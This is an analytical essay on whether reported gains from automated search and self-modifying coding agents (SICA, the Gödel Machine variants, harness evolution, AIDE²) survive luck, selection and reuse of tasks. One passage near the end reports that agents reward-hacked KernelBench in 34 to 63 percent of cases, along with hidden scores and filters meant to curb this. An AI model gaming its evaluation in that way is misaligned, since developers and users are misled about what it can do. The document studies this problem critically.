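A harness change that compensates for one model's weakness may be useless or harmful with another model. *SelfSearch* (2026) tested this by running two of its evolved agents on SWE-bench Verified with models that were not used in the search. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the success rate rose from 81.7% to 83.3% and 85.0%. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it rose from 75.0% to 79.2% and 76.7%. All four changes were positive, but the percentages are consistent with 120 attempts per agent, which would make each gain only two to five extra successes.

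Tasks used to develop a harness are still not fresh when a different model attempts them. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), a harness developed with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate by 8.0 points on the tasks used in the search, but by 3.4 points on held-out tasks. The search tasks were only about a tenth of the total, so the difference may be due to chance. Alternatively, some changes may have suited those particular tasks and helped any model that attempted them. The 3.4-point gain is the better estimate of transfer because both the model and the tasks were new. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) reports separate tests for new benchmarks and new models, which makes it easier to tell whether a harness depends on its original tasks or its original model.

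## What did automated search for machine-learning models teach?

Automated loops that try many variants and keep the best ones existed before language-model agents. In hyperparameter optimisation, a program tries different settings for training a model, such as the size of each learning step, and keeps those that score best on validation data (examples left out of training). Neural architecture search does the same for the structure of a neural network. By 2018, researchers had published many search methods with impressive results, and some began to ask how much of the improvement came from the search.

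### Random search as a baseline

Random search draws variants at random, scores them and keeps the best. It does not use earlier results to choose new variants, so a more sophisticated method should beat it on the same computing budget. This makes it a natural baseline. It is harder to beat than it sounds, because if 5% of the variants are good enough, 60 random draws will include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

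Early papers rarely gave it a fair chance. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, point out that the developers of one leading method, ENAS, had compared it with a single random network. The developers of another, DARTS, had used eight random networks on one benchmark and 24 on another. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computing time as DARTS. They also stopped weak candidates early, by training every network briefly, giving the best quarter four times as much training, and repeating this. That let them try over 300 networks on Penn Treebank, a test of predicting the next word, and over 700 on the image benchmark CIFAR-10. Lower numbers are better in both columns:

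| Search method | Penn Treebank (perplexity) | CIFAR-10 (average error) |
|---|---|---|
| Random search in the DARTS paper | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85% |

DARTS's lead on Penn Treebank fell from 3.5 points of perplexity against the old baseline to 0.5 against the stronger one. On CIFAR-10, its lead fell from 0.51 percentage points to 0.25.

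The last row uses weight sharing, in which the candidate networks share one set of trained weights, so the search can score a network without training it from scratch. The results in this row got worse when Li and Talwalkar repeated the search with new seeds. Perplexity rose from 55.5 to 56.5, and all five repeats on CIFAR-10 had a higher error than the first run. Li and Talwalkar had chosen the search's settings partly because the first run did well with them, so some regression to the mean was likely.

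Readers of other papers could seldom check for this kind of luck. Li and Talwalkar reviewed 12 papers from leading conferences that introduced new search methods. None supplied all the code, random seeds and tuning details needed to reproduce its result exactly. Most reported only the best network, presumably from a single run of the search.

Li and Talwalkar suggest reporting a method's "multiple of random search", meaning how many times as much computing random search would need to get the same result. If random search takes ten days to find what a method finds in two, the method has a multiple of five.

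### Gains from the search space and the training recipe

Random search did well partly because experts had already limited the search space to good networks. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, tested eight search methods on five image datasets. For each combination of method and dataset, they used the same training recipe on eight networks that the method found and eight drawn at random from the same search space. This test is easier than beating random search, because the method has to beat only the average random network, not the best of many. By their figures, the search methods did better in 27 of the 40 combinations and worse in 13, with an average relative gain of about 0.14%.

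The training recipe mattered much more than the search method. When Yang and colleagues trained eight random networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy varied by over 3 points between the simplest recipe and the most elaborate, which added longer training, altered copies of the images and other tricks. The largest gain from any search method on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. With the most elaborate recipe, the best of the eight networks reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the record at the time. A team that introduced a new search method along with a better recipe could easily have credited the search with a gain that came from the recipe.

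The search space also left little room for improvement. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random networks from the space that DARTS uses, and all scored between 96.18% and 97.56%, with an average of 97.03%. Replacing the space's building blocks with deliberately poor ones shifted the scores by only 0.18 points. In such a narrow range, training noise can easily change the ranking. When they trained 32 networks twice with different seeds, the rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.48. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, this implies about two thirds of a network's lead over the average would remain after retraining. The best of the 214 networks led by 0.53 points, of which perhaps 0.36 reflected a real advantage.

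In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Yu, Sciuto and colleagues ran each of several methods ten times with new seeds and compared the results with random networks. On Penn Treebank, the random networks had an average perplexity of 60.1, compared with 59.9 for ENAS, 60.6 for DARTS and 62.0 for NAO. On CIFAR-10, ENAS and NAO beat the random networks by small but statistically significant margins of 0.35 and 0.42 points, while DARTS's gain of 0.18 points was not significant.

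The results were weak partly because weight sharing produced misleading scores. Yu and colleagues built a small search space of 32 language networks and trained each one separately ten times to measure its real quality. The ranking from shared weights had a correlation of −0.004 with the real ranking, compared with 0.195 in a space of image networks. A search method can't do much better than random choice if its scores are unrelated to quality. When Yu and colleagues trained the candidates separately in the image space, the search methods clearly beat random sampling.

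Later comparisons gave mixed results. *To Share or Not To Share* (2020) found that weight sharing rarely brought a significant improvement over random search. But Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, tried a series of larger and harder search spaces for recognising and locating objects in images, and found substantial gains over random search in some of them. To beat random search, a good method probably needs a space whose variants differ a lot, so a tie in a narrow space doesn't show that the method would be useless elsewhere.

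### When a better score means a worse model

A search can also make a model perform worse on test data while its validation score improves. Cawley and Talbot demonstrated this with synthetic data in 2010, but found less evidence of it on real data.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer call the effect overtuning, and *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* gives a way to measure it. Suppose that a search has three incumbents in turn, with true accuracies of 80%, 84% and 83%. The search has overtuned by 1 point, because it replaced a better version that it had already found. To compare searches, they divide this loss by the largest gain the search had achieved:

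relative overtuning = (best incumbent − final incumbent) / (best incumbent − starting version)

Here the value is 1/4, so the search lost a quarter of its gain. A value above 1 means that the final version is worse than the starting one. Overtuning differs from inflation because a search can report a score that is far too high and still keep its best version.

Schneider and colleagues calculated relative overtuning for seven large collections of past tuning runs. About 60% of runs had no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of their gain, but about 10% ended up worse than they started. These percentages exclude the 38% of runs in which tuning barely improved the test score, because the ratio is unstable when the gain is near zero. Mild overtuning is probably rarer than the figures suggest, because the formula compares the final version with the best test result among the incumbents,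 which is subject to the winner's curse.

The share of runs with overtuning varied between collections, from almost none to more than half. In an analysis of 14,400 random searches, using 5,000 examples instead of 500 roughly halved the odds of overtuning. Repeated cross-validation, which averages the score over many splits of the data, cut the odds by almost 40% compared with a single split. Longer searches raised the odds at first, but the effect then levelled off.

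Some remedies have drawbacks. In a study of 118 datasets that Schneider and colleagues cite, reserving separate examples for the final choice made the chosen models worse, because it left less data for tuning. In Schneider and colleagues' own analysis, stopping the search early reduced overtuning only slightly, possibly because it also prevented the search from finding better settings.

### Retesting the incumbent and racing the candidates

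Researchers who tune general-purpose algorithms, such as programs that solve scheduling problems, have long dealt with noisy scores. A program may be fast on one problem and slow on the next, so its average speed on a few problems is a poor estimate of its overall speed. Two widely used tools, ParamILS and irace, account for this variation when setting the number of tests for each version.

ParamILS keeps testing its incumbent throughout the search. In its more careful mode, a challenger can take over only after it has completed at least as many tests as the incumbent and done at least as well on them. If the incumbent's early score was inflated by luck, further testing tends to bring it down. Suppose an agent with a true pass rate of 50% solves 12 of its first 20 tasks, or 60%. After 80 more tasks, its expected score is 52%, and a slightly better challenger has a reasonable chance of beating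 it. Most self-improvement loops never retest the incumbent on new tasks.

In irace, candidates compete in a series of races. All candidates in a race attempt the same few tasks, a statistical test removes those that are clearly worse, and the survivors attempt more tasks. New candidates similar to the survivors then enter the next race. Removing weak candidates early concentrates testing on those that are harder to tell apart. For example, testing 16 candidates on 200 tasks each takes 3,200 evaluations. If half of the candidates drop out after 40 tasks, half of the rest after 80, and half of the remaining four after 120, the race takes only 1,280, and the two finalists still attempt all 200 tasks.

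A race works well when the early tests are a fair sample of the later ones, as when the tasks come in random order. Judging a network by its first hours of training is riskier. In Li and Talwalkar's rerun of DARTS, the network that ranked first of four after 100 passes through the data came last after 600. Racing also doesn't remove the winner's curse, so the winner still needs a fresh test. An algorithm designer can often generate thousands of new problems for that test, but an agent developer may have only a few hundred tasks in total.

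### Agents in machine-learning competitions

Language-model agents now do this kind of search by writing and revising whole training programs. MLE-bench tests them on 75 past Kaggle competitions. An agent builds a model, checks it on validation data and submits its best version. The submission earns a medal if it would have placed high enough among the human entrants.

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, ran several agents for 24 hours on each of 22 competitions. One of them, AIDE, always tries to improve the program with the best validation score. Judged by those scores, AIDE's medal rate appeared to keep rising throughout the run, but its real medal rate levelled off and then fell slightly.

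To see where the loss occurred, Toledo and colleagues let the agents search as usual but picked the final program by its test score. This raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. Using test scores throughout the search raised it by 9 to 17 points, so most of the loss came from the final choice. The agents had often written a better program than the one they submitted. But no selection rule usable in practice could recover all 9 to 13 points, because choosing by test score also picks programs that scored well by luck.

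The sources of improvement resembled those in architecture search. Running AIDE in Toledo and colleagues' software environment raised its medal rate from the published 35.2% to 45.9% with the same underlying model. With another model, better prompts for drafting, debugging and improving programs raised the rate from 39.8% to 45.5%. Replacing the greedy search with a more complex tree search then added only about 2 percentage points. *FML-bench* (2026), which compares six agents on 18 research tasks, likewise found that a simple greedy agent nearly matched the best tree search. More complex search tended to help on tasks where improvements were rare.

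Some of the same researchers later traced the falling medal rate to the way the agents scored themselves. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, note that earlier agents chose their own validation splits, so each program could benefit from a different lucky split. This is the unpaired comparison again. They built a new agent whose programs all face the same hidden validation examples, scored by a separate program. The table gives its average percentile among human entrants in 30 competitions:

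| Version of the agent | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, hidden validation examples | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agent scores itself | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed examples, but every program written from scratch | 64.0 | 65.2 |

With fixed examples, performance kept improving. Making the final choice on a fresh set of examples, instead of the ones that had guided the search, made little difference, so the search had not noticeably overfitted the examples that guided it. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorisation of the data, caused the earlier decline. However, the comparison doesn't separate luck from scoring errors, because the new procedure also took the scoring away from the agents. In one earlier case, a bug had produced perfect validation scores and ruined the rest of the search.

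The last row of the table is a matched-budget baseline, since it used the same eight processors without building on earlier programs. After 72 hours, the search that did build on them scored about 11 percentile points higher, roughly twice the standard error of the difference. This is reasonable evidence that the search itself helped. Bespoke Labs has since released a benchmark of 29 research tasks that tracks an agent's score on private test data over 24 hours, which should make it easier to tell progress from overfitting.

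### Autoresearch and the noise between seeds

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a simple loop called autoresearch. An agent edits the program that trains a small language model and runs it for five minutes. The agent keeps the edit if the validation loss improves and reverts it otherwise. According to VentureBeat, one overnight run of 126 experiments lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697. In a longer run, the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20.

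This rule greedily accepts or rejects each candidate after a single test, so the size of the noise matters. *AutoScientists* (2026), which describes teams of agents on a very similar task, puts the variation between seeds at about 0.001. If Karpathy's setup was equally noisy, the best of 126 useless changes would appear to lower the loss by about 0.0026. The real drop was 0.0282, more than ten times as large, so luck can't explain most of it.

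Individual changes are much harder to confirm. One of the seven improvements in *AutoScientists* lowered the loss by only 0.00042, and the agents confirmed it with a second seed. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 90 runs of each version, by the formula for detecting a gain between two noisy scores. The change also let the model take 2.2% more training steps in the same time, which is some evidence that it helped, but the two seeds add very little to that evidence.

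Karpathy tested all 20 of his changes together on a larger model, and training became 11% faster, Fortune (2026) reported. Nanochat's *Leaderboard* defines the measure as the time eight processors need to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on an average of 22 evaluations. That time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This is good evidence that the 20 changes help as a package, because the larger model wasn't used to choose them, but it can't show how many of the 20 helped.

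*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a loop that measures the variation between seeds before it accepts any improvement, then reruns the winning version with new seeds. If the gain is large enough compared with the noise, the loop undoes each edit in turn while keeping the rest, to test which ones matter. It runs a second seed for an edit only when the first result is unclear. This saves computing time, but the method can't reliably detect effects much smaller than the noise.

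### A significance rule for speed records

Some competitions require evidence that a result is more than luck. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which Keller Jordan started, people compete to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible. The final loss varies from run to run, so entrants must do enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss is no higher than 3.28. Entrants are exempt if they only make the code run faster, without changing how the model learns.

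If an entry's average loss is 3.279 and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.0015, it needs about 16 runs to pass the test. Requiring multiple runs prevents someone from cutting the training time a little too far and submitting the one lucky run that still reached the target.

The rule doesn't account for variants that the entrant tried and discarded. If an entrant tested 100 variants whose true average loss was exactly 3.28, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would pass. Choosing a variant first and then doing all the required runs afresh would solve this problem.

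The total progress is far too large to be luck. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculates that successive records made training 31 times faster. Ideas imported from elsewhere contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0 and newly invented ones 1.6. AI agents have recently set some of the records. Prime Intellect ran agents on a version of the speedrun focused on optimisers, the rules by which a model updates its weights. In about 10,000 runs, the agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to invent new ones and needed new human records to keep improving.

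### Testing whether agents can invent

A more direct test of invention would require agents to develop a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Suppose the human method lowers the loss by 0.10 and the agents' method lowers it by 0.02. The agents' log would record a success, but they would have achieved only a fifth of the human gain.

Training methods at least have a score that anyone can check. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests of research agents use tasks where success is easy to verify, while much of AI research is more open-ended. It concludes that agents can't yet do open-ended research, based on two case studies that it calls early evidence.

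## How well do published gains of self-modifying agents hold up?

Some coding agents apply this kind of search to their own source code. The best-known claims of self-improvement concern three of these agents. Their developers tested all three on SWE-bench Verified and reported gains of 8 to 36 percentage points, but the larger gains do not necessarily have stronger evidence.

### Three agents that rewrite their own code

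The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) is the simplest of the three. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), the best version so far reads the records of earlier versions, chooses an improvement and edits its own code. Accuracy makes up half of the score used to pick the best version, and cost and speed make up the rest.

The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues saves money on SWE-bench by testing each new version on 10 tasks, then on 60 if the version can still edit code. It adds another 140 only if the version solves more than 40% of the 60 and ranks among the top two.

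The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which version to modify by pooling the test results of each version's descendants. Its developers, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026, *Huxley-Gödel Machine*), also changed how the search picks its final version. It returns the one with the highest cautious estimate, roughly the lowest pass rate still compatible with its results. A short lucky streak is not enough to win, because a version that solved 3 of 3 tasks would have a cautious estimate of about 32%, while one that solved 34 of 60 would have about 42%.

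| | SICA | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline gain | 17% to 53% on SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified; 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot | 53.2% to 61.4% on SWE-bench Verified |
| Tasks used for selection | 50, plus three other sets of tasks | Up to 200 from SWE-bench; 50 from Polyglot | All 500 |
| Tasks behind the headline | The same 50 | The same 200; all 225 from Polyglot | The same 500 |
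| New versions tried | 15 | 80 on each benchmark | About 220 |
| Complete runs behind the headline | One | One on each benchmark | One |
| Error bars on the headline scores | None | None | None |
| Held-out or transfer tests | None for this run | The other Polyglot tasks, other models, and each benchmark's winner on the other benchmark | 207 unseen tasks from SWE-bench Lite, and another model |

The figure of 220 versions is an estimate. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's rule for creating versions lets their number grow as the number of tests to the power of 0.6, and the headline run used 8,000 tests, each of one version on one task.

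Repeating these runs would be expensive and slow. SICA's 15 rounds cost about $7,000, and one SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine takes about two weeks. Each headline result comes from a single run, so it can support only claims about the particular version of the agent that the run produced.

### How much of each gain could be luck?

The formula for the best of several equally good versions gives a rough ceiling on how much of each headline gain is due to luck. A score near 50% on SICA's 50 tasks has a standard error of 7.1 points, so the best of 16 equally good versions would score about 12.5 points too high. SICA's reported gain is 36 points. Reusing the same tasks can add to this luck, and in the worst of Hu and Tang's tests of prompt optimisers, the overstatement was nearly twice what the formula predicted. Even if luck accounted for 25 points of SICA's gain, about 11 points would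 be real.

SICA's other scores also point to a real improvement. The first four versions averaged 17.5% and the last four averaged 43.8%, a comparison that doesn't depend on picking the best version. But single scores are unreliable. Three consecutive versions near the end scored 44%, 27% and 53%, so the true success rate of the version behind the headline 53% is probably several points lower. It is also unclear how many attempts each score is based on, because some of the percentages are odd numbers, which 50 tasks marked once as pass or fail can't produce.

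Part of the gain may also come from speed. Robeyns and colleagues stop the agent after 300 seconds on a task, and the best version took an average of 117 seconds per task, down from 130.

The earlier estimate that luck added 8.6 points to the Darwin Gödel Machine's score is probably too high, because the tests were staged. The luckiest of 80 versions would score about 16 points too high on the first 60 tasks, but those tasks make up only 30% of the final score, so this luck would add about 5 points to it. Luck on the other 140 tasks can help only the few versions that reach them. Selection alone might therefore explain 5 to 9 points of the 30-point gain, or up to 17 if reuse doubled the effect.

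The Huxley-Gödel Machine's gain is much easier to explain by luck. If all 220 versions had been scored on all 500 tasks, the best score would be about 6 points too high. In practice, 8,000 tests are only enough to score 16 versions on every task, and the best of 16 scores would be about 4 points too high. The reported gain is 8.2 points, so selection could explain half of it or more, and selection plus some extra inflation from reuse could explain all of it. The cautious estimate mainly protects against choosing a version with few tests, and it can't remove luck on tasks that the winner has already attempted.

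*Mendel Gödel Machine*, a later system in the same family, reports a rise from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot. That gain is too large to be luck, even on a few dozen tasks. Comparing the system's versions during the search is harder, because the loop is more likely to test a version on tasks that some earlier version failed. Later versions may therefore face harder tasks than earlier ones did, and comparing their raw pass rates is not a paired comparison.

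### What happened on tasks outside the search

Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in several languages, gives the clearest before-and-after check on the Darwin Gödel Machine. The score rose 24 points, from 14.0% to 38.0%, on the 50 tasks used for selection. Zhang and colleagues then tested the first version and the best one on all 225 exercises and found a gain of 16.5 points.

The whole benchmark includes the 50 selection tasks, so even that figure may be slightly high. The percentages correspond to 32 and 69 solved tasks out of 225. If 7 and 19 of the selection tasks were solved, as before, then the number solved among the other 175 rose from 25 to 50, a gain of 14.3 points with a standard error of at most about 4. The gain on fresh tasks was therefore roughly 10 points smaller than the 24-point gain on the selection tasks, but it is still large and clearly not due to chance.

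The agents also kept some of their advantage on the benchmark they were not evolved on. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, up from 14.2% for the starting agent and almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. This is strong evidence that the SWE-bench run produced changes that are useful for programming in general. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from 20.0%. That gain is only nine tasks if the test used the same 200, and chance could explain it.

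Zhang and colleagues also ran the SWE-bench agent with other language models. The score rose from 23.0% to 33.0% with o3-mini and from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These tests reused the 200 selection tasks, so they covered new models but not new tasks. The rise with Claude 3.7 Sonnet may partly reflect the original agent's limited tools. That agent could run shell commands but could only view or replace whole files, and the loop added tools for reading and editing parts of a file. The stronger model seems to have gained more from the better tools than the model used in the search did.

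SICA has no comparable test for its SWE-bench gain. In a separate run on competition mathematics (AIME) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA), Robeyns and colleagues found little improvement. The starting agent averaged 76% on the two sets. It usually passed these questions to o3-mini, which on its own scores 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA. The harness had nothing to add and may have lowered the model's scores.

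Wang, Piękos and colleagues tested the Huxley-Gödel Machine on SWE-bench Lite after removing the 93 tasks that also appear in SWE-bench Verified. On the remaining 207 tasks, the score rose from 34.8% (72 tasks) to 40.1% (83 tasks). If the per-task change in score has a variance between 0.1 and 0.2, the standard error of this gain is 2 to 3 percentage points. The real gain is probably positive, but the data are also compatible with almost no gain.

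Their comparisons with other systems rest on even fewer tasks. The evolved agent beat SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, by 40.1% to 39.6% with the same model, a lead of one task. When all three self-modifying systems started from the same agent, the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 34 of 60 selection tasks, the Darwin Gödel Machine 32 and SICA 30, though SICA's run broke down less than halfway through its budget. These results can support a claim that the agent is about as good as the best human designs, but they are not enough to rank the three self-modifying systems.

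### A better harness or just more attempts?

A gain can be real on fresh tasks and still not come from a cleverer design. One change the Darwin Gödel Machine made to itself was to attempt a task several times and have a language model pick the best solution, which uses more compute on every task. To find out whether the search discovered anything beyond the benefit of extra attempts, one has to give the starting agent the same number of attempts. Zhang and colleagues compared their loop with versions that lacked self-improvement or the archive, but those comparisons don't isolate the effect of extra attempts.

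Wang and colleagues, whose study of harness evolution appeared in July 2026 and has since been revised, ran such a comparison on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. They used three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini) and began every method from the same minimal harness, which gave the model a shell and nothing else. Each method could make five attempts at each task:

- Parallel sampling makes five separate attempts and submits one of them.
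- Sequential refinement makes five attempts in a row, each informed by the one before.
- Harness evolution runs all the tasks, rewrites the shared harness in light of the results, and repeats.
- Harness scaling also rewrites the harness after each attempt, but separately for each task.

In one experiment the agents had no access to the tests that mark the tasks, so they had to judge their own work. In the other, they saw the test results and could submit any attempt that passed. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the three models and two runs:

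| Method | Without tests | With tests, solved at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 (single attempt) |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Harness evolution scored lowest of the four methods in both columns. Without tests, it lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%. With tests, it reached 79.0%, more than 11 points above the starting harness, but five attempts with the starting harness reached 82.0%. When the agent had only one attempt, the evolved harness solved 69.7% of tasks and the starting one 67.6%.

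Differences of 2 or 3 points in these results mean little, because GPT-5.4 mini with the starting harness scored 59.4% in one experiment and 56.9% in the other under the same setup. Parallel sampling and harness scaling are therefore indistinguishable without tests. Harness evolution scored about 5 points below parallel sampling, which is harder to attribute to noise.

Doubling the budget to ten attempts with Claude Opus 4.6 did not change the comparison much. Harness scaling then did best with tests, solving 94.4% of tasks at least once, just ahead of sequential refinement at 93.1%. Harness evolution solved 86.5%, still behind parallel sampling at 88.7%. Wang and colleagues left out the cost of rewriting the harness, which slightly favored both methods that rewrite it.

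The rewriting agent made sensible edits, telling the solver to produce a first version early, copy fragile files before changing them, and check the requirements before finishing. With harness scaling, many edits recorded facts about a single task, such as which version of a program to install. Wang and colleagues found that these notes saved time on tasks the agent could already solve but seldom helped it solve tasks it had consistently failed.

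This comparison shows how best to spend computing time on the same 89 tasks, but it may undervalue a harness that will be reused on later ones. A harness has to be found only once, whereas making five attempts takes five times as much computing on every future task, and picking the right attempt without tests is hard. If a firm has 10,000 tasks to do, a harness that solves 3 points more of them in a single attempt could easily be worth an expensive search.

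### How much does the zero on 34 tasks show?

Wang and colleagues divided the benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing among the evolved harnesses and 34 for the final test. The evolved harness raised the score by 1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, left it unchanged with GPT-5.4 and lowered it by 1.4 points with GPT-5.4 mini, so the average gain was about zero.

A test on 34 tasks is very imprecise, however. If the difference between two versions has a variance of 0.1 per task, one paired comparison has a standard error of √(0.1/34), or 5.4 points. Averaging two runs of three models reduces the noise from individual attempts, but all six results share the same 34 tasks. Suppose the true effect varies between tasks with a variance of 0.036, as in the earlier example, and attempts have a variance of about 0.07, which fits how often repeated attempts succeeded on this benchmark.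 Then the standard error is

√((0.036 + 2 × 0.07/6) / 34) ≈ 0.042

or 4.2 points. The 95% interval runs from about −8 to +8, and the test had a good chance of detecting only a gain of 12 points or more. It also leaves out the variation between runs of the search. So the result rules out a large general improvement in this setting, but a useful gain of 5 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

The choice of harness was even noisier, because a score on 10 tasks has a standard error of about 15 points. Choosing among a handful of similar harnesses by that score was close to choosing at random, and could well have missed a good one.

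The method seems to have barely improved the harness. For a single attempt, the gain on the full benchmark was only 2.1 points, even when the search had used those same tasks, and that is not reliably different from zero. This explains the contrast between the search tasks and the held-out tasks more simply than severe overfitting, which is how Wang and colleagues interpret it. Overfitting may also have occurred, but there was little gain for it to inflate.

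### Games that reward adaptation

The same team found much larger gains on games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small visual games whose rules and goals the agent has to discover by playing. The score on each level depends on the square of the ratio between a human's number of moves and the agent's, so an agent that needs twice as many moves gets a quarter of the credit. The starting harness here was a version of VISTA, a strong harness built for these games, with its memory switched off. The table gives average scores on the 25 public games, with at most 2,000 moves per game:

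| Harness | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, without memory | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| The agent can write and revise its memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| The agent can also write skills and tools | 77.5 | 38.2 |

For Claude Opus 4.8, the full gain is 34 points, with a standard error of 7 calculated from the scores for individual games. The score rose in 19 games, fell in four and stayed the same in two. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the gain is 17 points, with a standard error of 5. Neither gain is plausibly due to chance. Almost half of the gain for Claude Opus 4.8 came from the memory that VISTA normally has, so the improvement over the complete VISTA is 18 points.

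In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra misread the size of some symbols and could not reliably tell them apart. With memory alone, it was still stuck on the second of six levels after 1,415 moves. When it could write tools, it wrote one that compared the symbols pixel by pixel, and it won the game in 256 moves.

On five longer games from EdgeBench, including one about running a theme park, harness scaling raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. With only five games, the 95% intervals for both gains include zero, so the evidence is encouraging but weak.

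In all of these experiments, the agent adapted its harness to the game it was playing and was scored on that game. None tried the tools from one game on another. The results are good evidence that rewriting a harness during a long, unfamiliar task can work better than retrying with a fixed one, but the experiments didn't test whether a loop can find a harness that works on new tasks.

### When evolved harnesses did carry over

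In *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), nine models each tried to improve the harness of another, fixed model. They could test their changes on 160 tasks, and the final harness was then scored on 448 separate tasks. The gains on the separate tasks were large. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score from 29.7 to 46.3, compared with 47.5 for a harness designed by people, and even the least successful model gained 6.2 points. With 448 tasks, the standard error of these gains is probably about 2 points, and selection did not inflate them because those tasks were not used in the search.

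Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain came from tasks that require searching for information, where the score rose from 11.7 to 44.5. It rose by 11.0 points on general agent tasks and by only 3.2 on office tasks. The starting harness had only a shell and a way to submit an answer. These are poor tools for browsing the web but work well for Terminal-Bench, where the same kind of minimal harness already solved about two thirds of the tasks. This probably explains much of the disagreement with Wang and colleagues, who themselves suggest that Terminal-Bench leaves little room for a harness to help.

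Huang and colleagues also chose tasks on which the harness matters. They ran 2,329 candidate tasks with 12 harnesses, dropped the 397 on which better harnesses scored no higher, and preferred tasks with the strongest relationship between harness quality and score. This selection makes the benchmark good at ranking models by their skill at improving harnesses, but it also means that the 16.6-point gain would shrink on a random sample of similar tasks. The main results include no matched-budget baseline in which the starting harness gets extra attempts, so they don't show how much of the gain more computing time could have produced without a better harness.

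The models tended to find good designs within the first few rounds, and later changes sometimes made those designs worse. Running such a loop for longer would mainly add chances to get a high score by chance.

### AIDE² and its hidden scores

Srikanth and colleagues' self-improving research agent comes from AIDE², a system from their company, Weco, in which an outer loop rewrites an inner research agent. Weco completed three runs of the outer loop in all.

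The design deals with two of the problems above. The inner agent sees public scores while it works, but according to the website Noqta, the outer loop selects versions on private scores that the agent never sees. A trick that raises only the public score therefore doesn't help a version get selected. According to the conference site AI Engineer, the loop also compares versions under fixed evaluation budgets, which makes it harder for a version to win just by using more computing time.

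Hidden scores protect against cheating, but they don't remove the winner's curse, because they still decide which versions survive. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate what a greedy loop would do if no proposal were any better than the starting version and the errors were independent. The kth proposal beats everything before it with probability 1/(k + 1), so 99 proposals would produce

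1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

accepted changes on average. Weco's main run accepted seven out of 99. If its rule had been simple greedy acceptance, luck alone would produce seven or more about one time in nine. The number of accepted changes is therefore weak evidence of progress. The final agent's results on outside benchmarks are much better evidence.

The loop also reportedly reduced cheating. It added warnings against overfitting to the agent's instructions, checks on its output and a filter for suspicious outliers. Noqta reports that the share of cases with reward hacking on KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics processors, fell from 63% to 34%, compared with 42% for an agent tuned by people. Srikanth and colleagues' own figures show a fall from 55% to 32%. Both sets of percentages are consistent with 38 cases, so the two accounts differ by only four judgements. The fall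 looks substantial either way, but the advantage over the human-tuned agent is only three cases. All of these figures come from Weco's own tests, so an outside rerun of the loop would be valuable.

### What audits of the literature found

Many other papers now claim self-improvement, and two audits have examined how they support that claim. Arce's 2026 audit covered 41 papers on self-improving agents. According to its title, most of them fell into at least two evaluation traps. Hu and Tang report that the audit also found that the papers commonly omitted validity controls.

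Chen, Zhu and Zheng's audit is larger. They searched for papers with the phrase "recursive self-improvement", or a close variant, in the title or abstract, up to 17 October 2026. Of the 173 papers they found, 106 had appeared since the start of September. They coded the 114 that ran a loop and evaluated the result, and 90 of those described their own system as recursive self-improvement. The percentages below refer to the 90:

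| Evidence in the paper | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Some evaluation beyond the development tasks, even if the separation was partial or unclear | 90% |
| Evaluation on tasks that played no part in any selection | 60% |
| At least two complete reruns of the loop, with results measured outside the loop's own score | 22% |

"Any selection" includes choosing which saved version to report and tuning the loop's settings, so many papers pass the loose test but fail the strict one. SICA's SWE-bench result would fail the strict test. Few papers rerun their loops, which mainly weakens procedure claims, since these are about what a loop does on average.

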